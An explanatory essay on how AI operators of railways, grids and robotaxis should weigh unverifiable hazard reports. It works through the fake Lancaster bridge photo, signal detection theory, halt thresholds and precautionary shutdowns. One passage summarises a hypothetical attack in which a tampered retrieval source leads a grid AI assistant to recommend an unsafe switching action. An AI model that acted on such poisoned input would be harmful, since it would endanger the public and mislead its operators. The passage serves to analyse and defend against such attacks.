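# When AI systems running infrastructure should halt on hazard reports they cannot verify

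## What does an AI operator face when a hazard report cannot be checked?

An AI operator is an AI system with authority to run, slow or stop infrastructure, such as a railway line, part of a power grid or a fleet of driverless cars. Like human controllers, it receives hazard reports, which are messages from people, sensors or other systems warning that it is dangerous to continue. Some are unverifiable, meaning nobody can confirm or refute them before the operator has to act. Halting for all of them is costly and occasionally dangerous, while ignoring them all will eventually allow a real disaster. Forged reports, which their senders know to be false, make the choice harder.

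Human staff at Network Rail, which runs Britain's rail infrastructure, faced this choice in the early hours of 4 December 2025. A magnitude 3.3 earthquake had struck just off the Lancashire coast shortly after 11.23 the previous evening, according to Coates (2025), *‘Powerful’ late-night 3.3-magnitude earthquake rocks northwest England*. A photograph then spread on social media that appeared to show major damage to Carlisle Bridge, a railway bridge in Lancaster. Network Rail became aware of it at 00:30 and immediately suspended all services over the bridge, according to Misbar's *Trains Halted After AI-Generated Image Falsely Shows U.K. Bridge Collapse* (2025). Engineers inspected the bridge and found nothing wrong. 1News' *Trains cancelled over AI-manipulated photo of damaged UK bridge* (2025) reports that the stop lasted about an hour and a half and delayed 32 passenger and freight services.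 A rail expert told the BBC that few passengers noticed because most trains at that hour are sleeper or freight services, according to PetaPixel's *AI-Generated Photo of Damaged Bridge Temporarily Halts Rail Services* (2025). Network Rail still complained of "a completely unnecessary delay to passengers at a cost to the taxpayer".

Two weeks after the incident, the law firm CMS's *When a fake photo stops the trains* (2025) described the picture's origin as unverified and the use of AI as a suspicion. The British Transport Police knew of the incident and did not investigate. The rail minister, Lord Hendy, did call the image AI-generated in a written answer to Parliament, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Railways* (2025). According to his answer, Network Rail treated the picture like any other unconfirmed report, such as a phone call from a member of the public. In such cases staff slow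 or stop trains and send people to inspect, while also checking drivers' reports, CCTV and structural monitors. On this account, staff stopped the trains and inspected the bridge without first having to work out whether the photograph was genuine.

### Four possible outcomes

The staff on duty could halt or carry on, and the bridge could be damaged or sound. Any operator that answers a hazard report with a stop-or-go decision, human or AI, ends up in one of four places:

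| | The hazard is real | There is no hazard |
|---|---|---|
| **The operator halts** | Justified halt | Needless halt |
| **The operator carries on** | Missed hazard | Rightly carrying on |

The halt at Lancaster turned out to be needless, but that doesn't settle whether stopping was a mistake. At 00:30 the staff knew of an earthquake about an hour earlier and had a picture of a broken bridge. Given that evidence, keeping the trains running would arguably have been a worse decision, even though the outcome would have been better. Judging the decision requires estimates of the losses from the two possible errors. These losses determine the halt threshold, p*, which is the probability of a real hazard above which halting has the lower expected loss.

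Halting also teaches people more than carrying on does. After a halt, engineers inspect the bridge and find out whether the report was true. If the operator carries on, a safe crossing is only weak evidence that the report was false, since a damaged bridge may bear several trains before it fails. The records therefore include needless halts but omit many missed hazards, at least until something collapses. An operator that adjusts its behaviour using only those records will tend to carry on more often over time.

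### What makes a report unverifiable

Whether a report can be verified depends on how soon the operator must decide. Engineers took about ninety minutes to refute the Lancaster picture. A train a few minutes from the bridge would have crossed it long before then, so the report was unverifiable for the decision about that train. Stopping the trains gave the engineers time to check. This works on a railway because a stopped train is normally in a safe state, a condition in which a system can be left without causing harm. A grid operator cannot wait in the same way, because cutting the power to a city causes harm while somebody checks.

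The operator may also lack an independent source of information. Hendy lists drivers, cameras and structural monitors, which can all provide information about a bridge without relying on whoever posted the picture. If a bridge has none of these, somebody has to go there. The independence of reports matters more than their number, because two hundred people forwarding the same photograph still give the operator only one witness, who may be lying.

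How well an operator can judge a report also depends on who sent it. A controller can call back a track worker, ask exactly what the worker can see, and consider how reliable that person has been. An anonymous social media account has no known history of reliability and may never reply. Knowing the sender doesn't make a report true, but it helps the operator judge it when there is no time to inspect anything.

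### Base rates and the sources of false reports

When nobody can check a hazard report, the operator can still consider how often similar reports have turned out to be true. This frequency is called the base rate. An estimate of how likely the report is to be true should start at the base rate, then move up or down based on the report's details.

Fire services are a good example because crews who attend a supposed fire find out whether there is one. Crews in England attended 175,918 fires and 252,162 fire false alarms in 2025, according to *Fire and rescue incident statistics, year ending December 2025* (2026), published by MHCLG, the ministry responsible for fire services. The base rate of real fires was therefore about 41%, up from about 35% the year before. It rose because the number of fires grew by 29% in a year with a hot, dry summer, while the number of false alarms barely changed.

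So a base rate can shift a good deal without any change in the honesty of callers or the quality of detectors. The rate also depends on which reports the operator groups together. A report of a broken bridge is more likely to be true an hour after an earthquake than on a quiet night, and that timing made the Lancaster picture more believable, whether or not its maker planned it. The fire services' figure of 41% would still be a poor guess for bridges, which collapse far less often than buildings, cars and grassland catch fire. An operator that used it would halt far too readily.

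MHCLG also sorts the false alarms by cause, and its categories carry over well to other infrastructure:

- Equipment that went off in error, including by accident, produced 169,153 of them, or 67%.
- Honest error, where the caller really believed there was a fire, produced 77,302, or 31%.
- Malicious calls, the equivalent of forged reports, came to 5,707, or about 2%.

A false hazard report can come from a faulty detector, an honest mistake or a forger, and each calls for a different remedy. A faulty detector often repeats the same failure, so a log of its past alarms is informative, and somebody can repair it. A person who has made an honest mistake will usually answer follow-up questions truthfully, and the answers may expose the mistake. A forger will also answer questions, but will try to make the report believable. If the operator starts giving extra weight to reports with photographs,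 forgers will start including photographs.

The 2% is a poor guide to the risk of forgery at a particular target, because it reflects how many people currently bother to make malicious calls, and that could change quickly. It also covers only incidents that crews attended, so it leaves out any hoax that control-room staff recognised on the phone. Malicious fire calls were 16% lower in 2025 than ten years before, so these figures show no sign of a wave of AI-assisted hoaxes. Hoaxers would have to send English fire crews to some 428,000 more non-existent fires in a year to halve the 41% base rate, but ten more false messages would be enough to halve the rate for a single bridge that attracts ten reports a year.

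A single incident can also involve more than one category. Whoever made the Lancaster picture presumably knew it was false, but the people who passed it on may well have believed it, which would make their reports honest errors. An operator could question all of these people and correctly conclude that they were sincere without learning anything more about the bridge.

### What a forger may want

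Some people forge hazard reports to stop the trains, and each believed report causes an hour or two of disruption. Others want the operator to stop listening, so that it ignores a later, genuine warning. Ross Anderson describes this second aim for burglar alarms in *Locks and Alarms*, a chapter of his textbook on security engineering. He points out that a burglar can defeat an alarm by disabling it or merely by persuading the guards that it has become unreliable. The burglar can persuade them without touching the wiring, by setting off the alarm night after night until they stop coming.

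Defending against one of these aims makes the operator more vulnerable to the other. An operator that halts readily gives the disrupter what they want. If it demands more evidence before each halt, the disrupter gets less, but the operator becomes somewhat more likely to ignore warnings, which is what the other kind of forger wants. The operator will often be unable to tell which kind it is dealing with, because the first ten messages can look identical. A patient forger may achieve both aims, first causing halts and then leading the operator to disbelieve later reports.

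Some forgers probably don't think about the operator at all. In November 2026 China's Ministry of Public Security publicised the case of a man surnamed Ma, who had used AI tools to make a video of the glass-bottomed bridge at Zhangjiajie Grand Canyon breaking apart. He did it for attention, followers and online traffic, according to Global Times' *China’s MPS details 10 cases of AI-generated online rumors* (2026). An operator can't discourage this sort of forger by becoming harder to fool, because the video gets views whether or not anybody closes the bridge. The Lancaster picture may have been something similar, but there is no way to know without an investigation.

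### Where AI systems act and where they advise

People made every decision at Lancaster, and AI's only likely role was in creating the picture. How far AI systems have taken on the controllers' role varies widely between kinds of infrastructure.

Driverless taxis are the clearest case of AI operators in everyday use. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, reached 14 cities in September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In October it opened its rides to anyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa (Waymo, 2026, *From the road*). It gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in California alone in September, or about 51,000 a day, according to figures from the state regulator (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). The software drives the car and decides when to stop, though it can send a question to a human.

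AI also acts directly in some less visible places. Google announced in 2018 that an AI system was controlling the cooling of several of its data centres under human supervision. Two years earlier, the same project had only made recommendations, which staff carried out. In network defence, Microsoft's Defender software can cut a suspect computer off from the network or disable a user's account before an analyst reviews the case, which is in effect a small-scale halt.

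For power grids it is easier to find proposals than named deployments. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, distinguish four arrangements:

- The AI acts alone, within preset safety limits.
- The AI acts while a human watches and can override it.
- The AI must get human approval before it acts.
- Humans set the goals and limits, and the AI works inside them.

They consider the first suitable for balancing electrical loads within milliseconds, which people are too slow to do, and would require approval for restoring service after a failure. They give these as examples of what would fit each arrangement and don't identify a grid that works this way. They also note that the EU's AI Act permits fully automated operation of high-risk infrastructure systems but requires a design that lets people oversee them.

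An AI system that only advises can still pass on a forged report. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of frontier AI in critical infrastructure, describes a hypothetical grid company whose AI assistant helps staff diagnose faults. An attacker tampers with a source from which the assistant retrieves information. The assistant then recommends a plausible but unsafe switching action, and a tired human operator who is short of time accepts it. The human formally made the decision, but relied on a false report that seemed more credible because it came through the assistant.

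The British government has so far described AI on the railways as an aid. Hendy spoke in June 2025 of "significant opportunities" to improve services, reliability and safety, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Great British Railways* (2025). After Lancaster, he called AI a useful input that does not replace evidence. In neither answer did he describe an AI system with authority to stop a train. Driverless metro lines have existed for decades, but they generally run on fixed control logic that cannot weigh a doubtful message.

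An AI operator that can't verify something might ask a person, but staff may not be able to answer every request in time. This happened to Waymo on 20 December 2025, when a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put traffic lights out across major corridors. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car would sometimes request a confirmation check first. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the requests came in faster than staff could answer them, and the delays added to congestion on already jammed streets. Waymo paused the service and directed its cars to pull over.

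A car stopped in the road while it waits for an answer is much less safe than a stopped train. Waymo had about 1,000 robotaxis in San Francisco, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), which warned that hundreds of frozen cars could block emergency responders in an earthquake or a fire. The backlog there involved no forger and arose because many cars needed scarce human attention at the same moment, but somebody who could trigger enough of these requests on purpose might produce a similar one. Waymo responded by giving the cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". This gives them evidence besides the dark signal itself and should leave staff with fewer questions to answer, but it also makes the cars' behaviour depend more on the outage information being right.

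## How probable must a hazard be before halting is worth its cost?

To calculate the halt threshold, p*, let C be the cost of a needless halt. Let L be the net loss that a justified halt avoids, meaning the damage from a missed hazard minus the cost of the halt itself. If the hazard is real with probability p, then halting gains L with probability p and loses C with probability 1 − p, compared with carrying on. The expected gain from halting is therefore

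pL − (1 − p)C

and this is positive whenever p is greater than

p* = C / (C + L)

Suppose any halt on a rail bridge costs £10,000 in delays and a missed hazard costs £10 million. A justified halt then saves £9.99 million after the cost of delays (L), and the probability above which halting is worthwhile (p*) is 10,000 / 10,000,000, or 0.001. The operator should stop the trains even when it is 99.8% sure that the bridge is sound, because one justified halt saves as much as 999 needless halts cost.

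The £10,000 is close to what the British railway loses when a lorry hits a bridge and trains are held up while somebody inspects it. Network Rail's *A vehicle hits a rail bridge every five hours* (2025) reports 1,666 such strikes in the year to March 2025, costing about £12 million in delays and cancellations, or about £7,200 each. Network Rail's *Mind the height* (2026) gives £13.25 million for 1,706 strikes the following year, or about £7,800 each, but this figure includes repairs. Some strikes cost far more, such as one at Harlaxton Road in Grantham that did £423,000 of damage and delayed passengers by 59 hours in total. The £10 million for a missed hazard is just a round number, and could be much too low if a full train were on the bridge.

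### Halting on every report

Suppose that people send 500 honest reports about this bridge every year, and that one of them is true. The base rate, written π, is 1/500 or 0.002, which is twice p*. An operator that cannot tell the reports apart should therefore halt for all of them. The one justified halt saves a net £9.99 million and the 499 needless ones cost £4.99 million, so halting every time saves £5.0 million a year compared with never halting.

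The numbers in this example are unrealistically large to make the arithmetic easy to follow. Britain's most frequently struck railway bridge, on Watling Street in Hinckley, was hit 26 times in 2025/26, and a bridge with a £10 million hazard every year would presumably be closed and rebuilt.

Halting for every report is better here than halting for none, but it ignores the information the reports contain. Some will come from track workers who can describe the damage, and others from people who saw a shadow. The operator could do better by halting only for the more convincing reports, if it knew how convincing a report had to be to justify a halt.

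### Signal detection theory

Engineers worked on a similar problem in the early 1950s. In *The theory of signal detectability*, Peterson, Birdsall and Fox (1954) considered an observer who receives a varying voltage over a fixed interval and must decide whether it is noise alone or contains a signal. Psychologists soon applied the same mathematics to human perception, and David Green and John Swets set it out in a standard textbook, *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics*, in 1966. An operator who receives a hazard report must likewise decide whether it is true, which corresponds to a signal, or false, which corresponds to noise.

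The theory assumes that the observer can combine all the evidence into a single score. An operator's score might go up if a photograph matches the bridge's actual structure, and down if a train has just crossed without trouble. True reports score higher on average, but the scores of true and false reports overlap, because a frightened passenger may describe real damage badly and someone who is honestly mistaken may send a sharp photograph.

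*Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) illustrates the overlap with a test for glaucoma, an eye disease that usually raises the pressure in the eye. In its simplified example, healthy eyes have pressures from 0 to 40 and diseased eyes from 10 to 50. A reading of 45 means the eye is diseased, but a reading of 25 could come from either. Even the most skilled doctor will make some wrong decisions based on this test.

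In the simplest version of the theory, the scores for true reports and the scores for false reports form bell curves of equal width. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two peaks, measured in standard deviations. When d′ is 0, the curves coincide and the scores don't help distinguish true reports from false ones. When d′ is 2, the curves still overlap, but an operator given one true report and one false one would score the true one higher about 92% of the time.

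The operator also needs a criterion, the score above which it halts. A lower criterion catches more real hazards but also produces more needless halts. Differences in criterion can make people with equal ability look unequal. *Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) gives the example of two participants in a memory test who say which faces they have seen before. Participant A recognises 84% of the old faces and wrongly "recognises" 16% of the new ones, while Participant B recognises 98% of the old faces but also 50% of the new ones. Their memories are equally good, with a d′ of 2, but A gets 84% of the answers right and B only 74% because B is readier to say yes.

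A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of real hazards caught against the share of false reports acted on, for every possible criterion. Changing the criterion moves the operator along its curve, and only better evidence, which raises d′, moves it to a higher one. So an operator that starts making fewer needless halts may have become better at judging reports, or may just be missing more hazards.

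### Where to put the criterion

The best criterion follows from the same costs as p*. Landy derives it in the handbook chapter *Signal Detection Theory* by comparing the expected value of each response.

Before the operator looks at a report's details, the odds that it is true are π / (1 − π), or 1 to 499 for the bridge. The score based on those details then multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of that score for a true report divided by its probability for a false one. A score that is ten times as common among true reports as among false ones multiplies the odds by ten.

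Halting is worthwhile when the resulting odds exceed C/L, which is the same condition as p > p*, written in odds. Rearranging it gives the smallest likelihood ratio that justifies a halt:

β* = ((1 − π) / π) × (C / L)

Swets and colleagues credit this result to Peterson, Birdsall and Fox. The first part of the formula raises the evidence needed to halt when real hazards are rare, and the second lowers it when missing a hazard would do great harm. Landy points out that airport baggage screeners face both pressures, since bombs are extremely rare and missing one would be a disaster. For the bridge, rarity contributes a factor of 499 and the costs a factor of 1/999, so the two nearly cancel and β* is about 0.5. The operator should therefore halt unless the report's details are at least twice as typical of false reports as of true ones.

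With bell curves of equal width, Landy's formula for the criterion is

c = d′/2 + ln(β*) / d′

where c is the number of standard deviations above the average score of a false report. With d′ = 2 and β* = 0.5, c comes to about 0.65. About 91% of true reports score higher than this, and so do 26% of false ones. Over an average year the operator makes about 129 halts, of which 128 are needless, and gains about £7.8 million. That is £2.8 million better than halting for every report, although it now misses 9% of real hazards.

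The gain depends heavily on the quality of the evidence. Here is the same bridge with the best criterion for each level of sensitivity:

| Sensitivity, d′ | Real hazards caught | Needless halts a year | Gain a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 499 | £5.00 million |
| 1 | 88% | 288 | £5.95 million |
| 2 | 91% | 128 | £7.82 million |
| 3 | 96% | 51 | £9.06 million |

An operator that could perfectly tell true reports from false ones would gain £9.99 million. Raising d′ from 2 to 3, perhaps by fitting a camera or a strain gauge, would be worth about £1.2 million a year. Fine-tuning the criterion matters less. If the operator with d′ = 2 set its criterion halfway between the two peaks (β = 1), it would lose only about £0.2 million a year compared with the best setting.

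An operator that produces a trustworthy probability for each report can compare it directly with p*, without using β* or the bell curves. If that probability already reflects how rare real hazards are, demanding extra evidence because they are rare would count the base rate twice and make the operator miss hazards it should have acted on.

### A rule can be optimal and still nearly always wrong

In this example, only about one in 142 of the operator's halts turns out to be justified. No other criterion for halting does better on the same evidence, though anyone who watched the operator for a few months would probably conclude that it was broken.

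Suppose the managers respond by telling the AI to halt only when a hazard is more likely than not. It would then almost never halt, so it would catch fewer than 2% of real hazards, and its yearly gain would drop from £7.8 million to less than £0.2 million. Yet it would make the right decision on 99.8% of reports, up from 74%. It would also score 99.8% if it ignored every report. The share of correct decisions is therefore a poor way to grade an operator when hazards are rare and missing one is expensive.

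Alarm researchers have reached the same result many times. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, found that even when a collision-warning device has a high detection rate and few false alarms, the probability of a crash after a warning can be quite low because crashes are so rare. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) make the same point about automated detectors, even very sensitive ones with very strict thresholds. They add that people often respond to such warnings slowly or not at all, a drawback that the bridge calculation leaves out.

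Swets and colleagues describe an extreme case, a detector for plastic explosives in luggage that the US Federal Aviation Administration considered in the 1980s. It would have caught 95% of bombs and wrongly flagged 5% of harmless bags, producing an estimated five million false alarms for every bomb it found. Those figures imply that about one bag in 95 million contained a bomb.

A ratio of five million false alarms to one true alarm isn't enough on its own to reject the machine. If opening a bag cost £5, five million needless searches would cost £25 million, which is well below the loss of a full airliner. If each alarm meant clearing the terminal, using the machine would be absurd. The ratio of false alarms to true ones has to be compared with L/C, the loss avoided by a true alarm divided by the cost of responding to each alarm.

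When a condition is rare, a second positive test can still leave it unlikely. Swets and colleagues cite an analysis of HIV screening among a company's employees, about 0.3% of whom had the virus. Even after positive results on both the best screening test and the best confirmatory test, the probability of infection was only 13%. With a halt threshold of 0.001, a 13% probability of a hazard would be far more than enough to stop a train, but the same probability would be a very poor basis for telling someone that they are infected.

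When Swets and colleagues wrote, purchasers of cockpit warning systems still commonly demanded a high detection rate without mentioning false alarms, and manufacturers went along with this. Any detector can meet such a specification by going off all the time. Similarly, an AI operator with a target for missed hazards but none for needless halts could meet its target by always halting.

### When nobody knows the size of the loss

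The figure of £9.99 million looks precise, but nobody could really estimate the consequences of a bridge failure that well. It depends on whether a train is on the bridge, how fast it is going and how many people are aboard. The following table shows what happens if L is ten times smaller or ten times larger, with everything else unchanged and d′ at 2:

| Net loss avoided, L | Halt threshold, p* | β* | Real hazards caught | Needless halts a year |
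|---|---|---|---|---|
| £0.999 million | 0.0099 | 5.0 | 58% | 18 |
| £9.99 million | 0.0010 | 0.50 | 91% | 128 |
| £99.9 million | 0.0001 | 0.05 | 99% | 345 |

So p* moves by almost exactly the same factor as L, from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, and the operator goes from halting about every three weeks to halting almost every day. Two competent engineers who disagreed about L by a factor of ten could agree on the probability that a report was true and still reasonably disagree about whether to stop the trains.

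Underestimating the harm costs the operator more than overestimating it. Suppose the operator assumes £9.99 million. If the truth is £0.999 million, it halts too often and is about £0.8 million a year worse off than if it had used the true figure. If the truth is £99.9 million, it halts too seldom and is about £6.1 million a year worse off. This suggests leaning towards the higher estimates, at least when C is well known.

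An operator that is unsure about L should use the average of its possible values, weighted by how likely each one is, because the expected gain from halting rises in direct proportion to L. If the three values in the table are equally likely, the average is about £37 million, not the middle value of £9.99 million, and p* falls to about 0.00027. The average depends mostly on the worst case. This is a slight concern because the worst case usually has the least evidence behind it, and somebody who wanted more halts could get them by imagining a bigger disaster. The operator should estimate C with the same care, since that estimate may also be too low if halting can injure people.

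### What the calculation takes for granted

In the example, the operator knows that one report in 500 is true, but real organisations often don't know this base rate. The psychologists Paul Meehl and Albert Rosen complained in 1955 that base rates for psychological tests were "virtually never reported", which made it hard to know whether a test improved on guessing from past experience.

An operator would learn very slowly from one bridge how often reports are true. If each report has a 1 in 500 chance of being true, there is a 37% chance that a year of 500 reports will contain no true one, and a 5% chance that three years of reports will contain none. Three years without a true report would therefore be weak grounds for deciding that the reports are worthless, or for confidence in the original figure. If the real rate were 1 in 5,000, halting on every report would lose about £4.0 million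 a year instead of gaining £5.0 million.

An operator also needs to adjust its criterion when the base rate changes. Swets and colleagues found that manufacturers had set the thresholds of HIV tests for screening donated blood and did not change them when clinics began using the tests to diagnose people. Infection rates in the groups tested ranged from about 30 per 100,000 among low-risk blood donors to about 45,000 per 100,000 among visitors to methadone clinics. If the costs of errors were the same for each group, the best value of β would range from about 3,000 for the donors to nearly 1 for the clinic visitors. A bridge operator would face a similar problem if it used the same criterion on quiet nights and in the hour after an earthquake. Even if the costs, and so p*, were the same on both occasions, it would need less evidence to reach p* after the earthquake.

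To calculate p*, somebody has to express deaths, delays and repair bills in the same unit, though it doesn't have to be money. The National Academies' *Appendix D* applies the same formula to medical screening and uses years, weighing a loss of 0.05 years from a false positive against a gain of 0.5 years from a true positive. If 10% of the population is ill, β is 0.9.

Many people would rather not say how many false alarms they would accept to avoid one miss, and publishing such a number invites criticism. In *Misses vs. False Alarms in High-Stakes Decisions*, Herzog (2016) notes that decision makers in health care are often unable or reluctant to reveal how they weigh benefits against harms, or are unaware of it. Swets and colleagues observe that no court has ever given a number for how many safe people should be hospitalised to avoid releasing one violent patient.

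Any consistent threshold for halting implies a trade-off between averted disasters and needless halts, even if the operator never chose a number. An operator that halts only when a hazard is at least 5% likely treats one justified halt as worth 19 needless ones. If each needless halt costs £10,000, it is valuing an averted bridge disaster at £190,000. Its owners might well change the threshold if they saw that figure.

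Leaving the threshold to individual judgement can also produce very inconsistent decisions. In the 1970s the US Air Force took 149 metal specimens to 17 bases and asked 121 technicians to find the cracks using ultrasound and 133 to find them using electrical eddy currents. Swets and colleagues report that some technicians raised almost no false alarms and others raised them on nearly every uncracked specimen. The results varied partly because skill differed a lot between bases, but the technicians also had no common standard for how much evidence should count as a crack. Landy adds that people seem to be bad at choosing a threshold when one outcome is much rarer than the other. Software can at least apply the same threshold every time, though a wrong threshold would then affect every site that uses it.

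The formula adds up losses, so it treats one loss of £10 million as no worse than a thousand losses of £10,000. That may be acceptable for a national railway, but a small company that would go bankrupt after one disaster has good reason to halt at probabilities below p*.

The calculation treats reports as independent, each bringing new information and requiring its own halt. In practice, reports often come in groups. If the 499 false reports came in groups of about five, with each group prompted by a single loud noise or odd shadow, one halt would be enough for each group. Always halting would then cost about £1 million a year in needless halts, not £5 million.

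Bunching also makes it easy to count the same evidence twice, which Swets and colleagues warn would "artificially double its impact". This can lead an operator to halt too rarely as well as too often. Suppose somebody reports damage, and a driver who has just crossed says that everything felt normal. If drivers say this 0.6 times as often when the bridge is damaged as when it is sound, the probability of damage falls from 0.002 to 0.0012, which still justifies a halt. A second driver who crossed separately and said the same would lower it to about 0.0007, which is low enough to keep the trains running. But if the second message comes from a colleague repeating what the first driver said, the probability is still 0.0012, and the trains should stop.

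Wixted notes that measured ROC curves often lack the symmetry that bell curves of equal width produce. This matters most for an operator with a very strict or very lenient criterion, because its results depend on the tails of the distributions, where it has the fewest past cases to learn from. The 91% and 26% are therefore best read as an illustration. An operator with a good archive of resolved reports could use its own measured ROC curve instead.

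Everyone who reports damage to the imaginary bridge is honest, so the operator's choice of criterion doesn't affect π or d′. Forgers would adapt to the criterion, which can change both.

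## Does precaution always favour halting?

The bridge calculation needs a probability and a loss, and an operator may have poor estimates of both. Many people would then fall back on precaution and say that when something terrible might happen, the operator should stop first and investigate afterwards. For an AI operator with an unverifiable report, the argument goes like this:

1. If the report is true, carrying on may cause a catastrophe that nobody can undo.
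2. Nobody knows how probable that is.
3. Stopping is safe and cheap.
4. Therefore the operator should stop.

The precautionary argument for stopping the trains at Lancaster was good mostly because stopping them was safe and caused little disruption. In such cases the halt threshold is so low that almost any reasonable estimate of the hazard's probability will exceed it, and the exact figure hardly matters. If stopping could itself kill people, the operator faces a possible disaster either way, and the argument does not help in choosing between them.

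### Safe states

A stopped train is usually safe because its brakes hold it and the signals behind it keep other trains away. But a train with a fire on board is in more danger if it stops in a tunnel than if it keeps going, and passengers stuck for hours on a hot day may climb down onto the track.

Other infrastructure can't be shut down without causing harm. An aircraft in flight can stop safely only by landing, which may take half an hour or more. A hospital can postpone operations and divert ambulances, but it can't switch off its ventilators. If a water company shuts off a supply it suspects is contaminated, it stops people drinking the water but leaves fire hydrants dry, and the loss of pressure can let dirty groundwater seep into the pipes. A power cut stops lifts, traffic lights and home medical equipment, and engineers may need many hours to restart a grid after a total blackout.

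How long a halt lasts also matters. A hospital with a backup generator can cope with a power cut until the fuel runs out. The operator needs to know how long the system can safely stay halted, and whether anyone can check the report in that time.

### The Colonial Pipeline shutdown

Just before 5 a.m. on 7 May 2021, an employee of Colonial Pipeline, which runs the largest fuel pipeline in the United States, found a ransom note on the company's office network. A supervisor ordered a halt. Staff began the shutdown at about 5:55 and had stopped all 5,500 miles of pipeline by 6:10, according to written testimony by the chief executive, Joseph Blount. They wanted to keep the malware out of the separate network that controls the pipeline, "if it had not already" got there.

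Nobody knew that morning whether the intruders could change the pressure or flow in the pipes. Blount told senators that the company "probably did not know the answer to that for days" (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, *Threats to Critical Infrastructure*, 2022). By 8 June, investigators had still not confirmed any evidence that the intruders had reached the control network. Staff also feared a physical attack, so they drove 29,000 miles along the pipeline, more than five times its length, and found no damage.

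The idle pipeline was fairly safe. Colonial kept it under pressure, ready for a restart, and sent people to read the gauges by hand. Most of the harm fell on Colonial's customers, since the pipeline carried about 45% of the East Coast's fuel. Drivers panic-bought petrol, and by the following Thursday about 70% of petrol stations in North Carolina had run out, along with about half of those in Virginia, South Carolina and Georgia, according to BOE Report (2021). Blount described people fighting in queues and filling rubbish bags with petrol. His main concern on the first day had been fuel for ambulances and other emergency services.

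The Colonial Pipeline shutdown raised petrol prices in the affected areas by an average of only 4 cents a gallon, most of it after the pipeline had reopened, according to the University of Kansas' *Cyberattack on Colonial Pipeline affected gas prices far less than initially reported* (2021). The economists Tsvetan Tsvetanov and Srishti Slaria reached this estimate by using daily city-level prices to separate the effect of the shutdown from that of rising demand. The pipeline carries roughly 100 million gallons a day, so the increase comes to about $4 million on a day's supply. But the average price doesn't reflect the trouble caused to people who couldn't find any petrol to buy.

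The harm from a halt can therefore grow faster than the halt's length. On the first morning, petrol stations still had fuel in their tanks, so a stop of a few hours would have affected customers little. By Tuesday, another day would do much more harm, so staying shut needed a stronger reason than the original shutdown. During a long halt, an operator should keep asking whether the remaining risk justifies another hour or day.

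Such a review is less useful if the operator can't restart quickly. Colonial stopped its pipeline in fifteen minutes but did not restart it until Wednesday afternoon, and deliveries took several more days to return to normal. The delay was partly due to caution, but the company also had to restore office systems it needed for a safe restart.

It is hard to say whether this halt was needless. Investigators could find a clean control network either because it was never in danger or because shutting it down and isolating it kept the malware out.

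### California's preventive power shutoffs

Power companies in California sometimes shut off electricity before anything has gone wrong. Strong winds can blow branches into power lines or bring the lines down, and the same winds spread any fire that starts. Power lines caused about 10% of the state's wildfire ignitions from 2015 to 2020 but 70% of the damage, according to *Security Constrained Optimal Power Shutoff* (2023). One of these fires, the Camp Fire of 2018, killed 85 people and left the utility Pacific Gas & Electric (PG&E) facing $30 billion in liabilities, which drove it into bankruptcy.

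*Balancing Wildfire Risk and Power Outages through Optimized Power Shut-Offs* (2020) explains that switching off a line is the only way to remove its ignition risk completely in extreme conditions. At the peak in October 2019, shutoffs left almost a million customer accounts without power. PG&E still uses them, and for one in May 2026 it relied partly on models of fire spread and partly on live reports of new fires, according to its *PSPS Post Event Report* (2026).

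The shutoffs harm some people's health. *Co-exposure to planned power outages and wildfire PM2.5 and acute healthcare utilization* compared hospital use on days with and without shutoffs from 2013 to 2019. Severe shutoffs raised the odds of a same-day emergency visit or unplanned admission for breathing problems by about 6% (95% confidence interval 2% to 11%). The increase was larger for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung condition. *Beneath the smoke* points out that if a fire breaks out anyway, people without power can't run air filters against the smoke.

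Fires can still start after a precautionary power shutoff. In October 2019, PG&E cut power to customers on local lines at noon but left a nearby high-voltage transmission line running. At 9:20 p.m. that day, a fault on that line started the Kincade Fire, California's largest that year, which burned more than 77,000 acres and destroyed about 375 structures. The shutoff left customers without power but did not prevent the fire, because it did not include the transmission line.

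Estimates of the fires avoided vary widely. After one of the 2019 shutoffs, PG&E found more than 400 cases of damage or hazards on its lines. PG&E's *Why We Do PSPS* credits that shutoff with preventing fires that would have burned over 3 million acres, an area containing nearly 258,000 buildings. The acreage and building figures come from simulations of what would have happened if the lines had been live. Inspectors can find a branch on a line, but they can't see whether it would have started a fire, so the company doesn't know how much harm the shutoff prevented.

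In *Economic Consequences of Wildfire Adaptation*, Horing, Sue Wing and Lisk (2023) show how much the estimated benefit of preventing fires depends on the number of fires assumed. They took 35 simulated fires from 2019, which together would have done roughly ten times as much damage to buildings as the year's actual fires. But utilities had started an average of only 4.5 large fires a year over the previous decade, so counting all 35 as prevented would probably have greatly exaggerated the benefit. They instead drew 10,000 random samples averaging 4.5 fires each.

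On this more cautious count, the 2019 shutoffs had a slight net cost to the state on average. Most of them avoided no losses, but a few avoided catastrophic ones. In the worst 5% of simulations, fires would have reduced household welfare in some counties by 5% or more. The model includes only damage to buildings and their contents. Counting deaths, injuries and smoke from the fires might well turn the net cost into a benefit, though the model also omits the extra hospital visits that the shutoffs caused.

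Other estimates disagree on whether the shutoffs' benefits exceed their costs. City Journal's *Fire on the Mountain* cites a report, co-written by its author, that put the cost of the October 2019 shutoff to 750,000 customers at about $850 million to $1.7 billion, or roughly $1,100 to $2,300 per customer, and judged that this exceeded the benefits. The La Follette School's *Reforming California's Electrical Grid to Decrease Impacts of Wildfires* estimates that continuing the shutoffs would bring a net benefit of $2.07 billion to $6.73 billion over 30 years.

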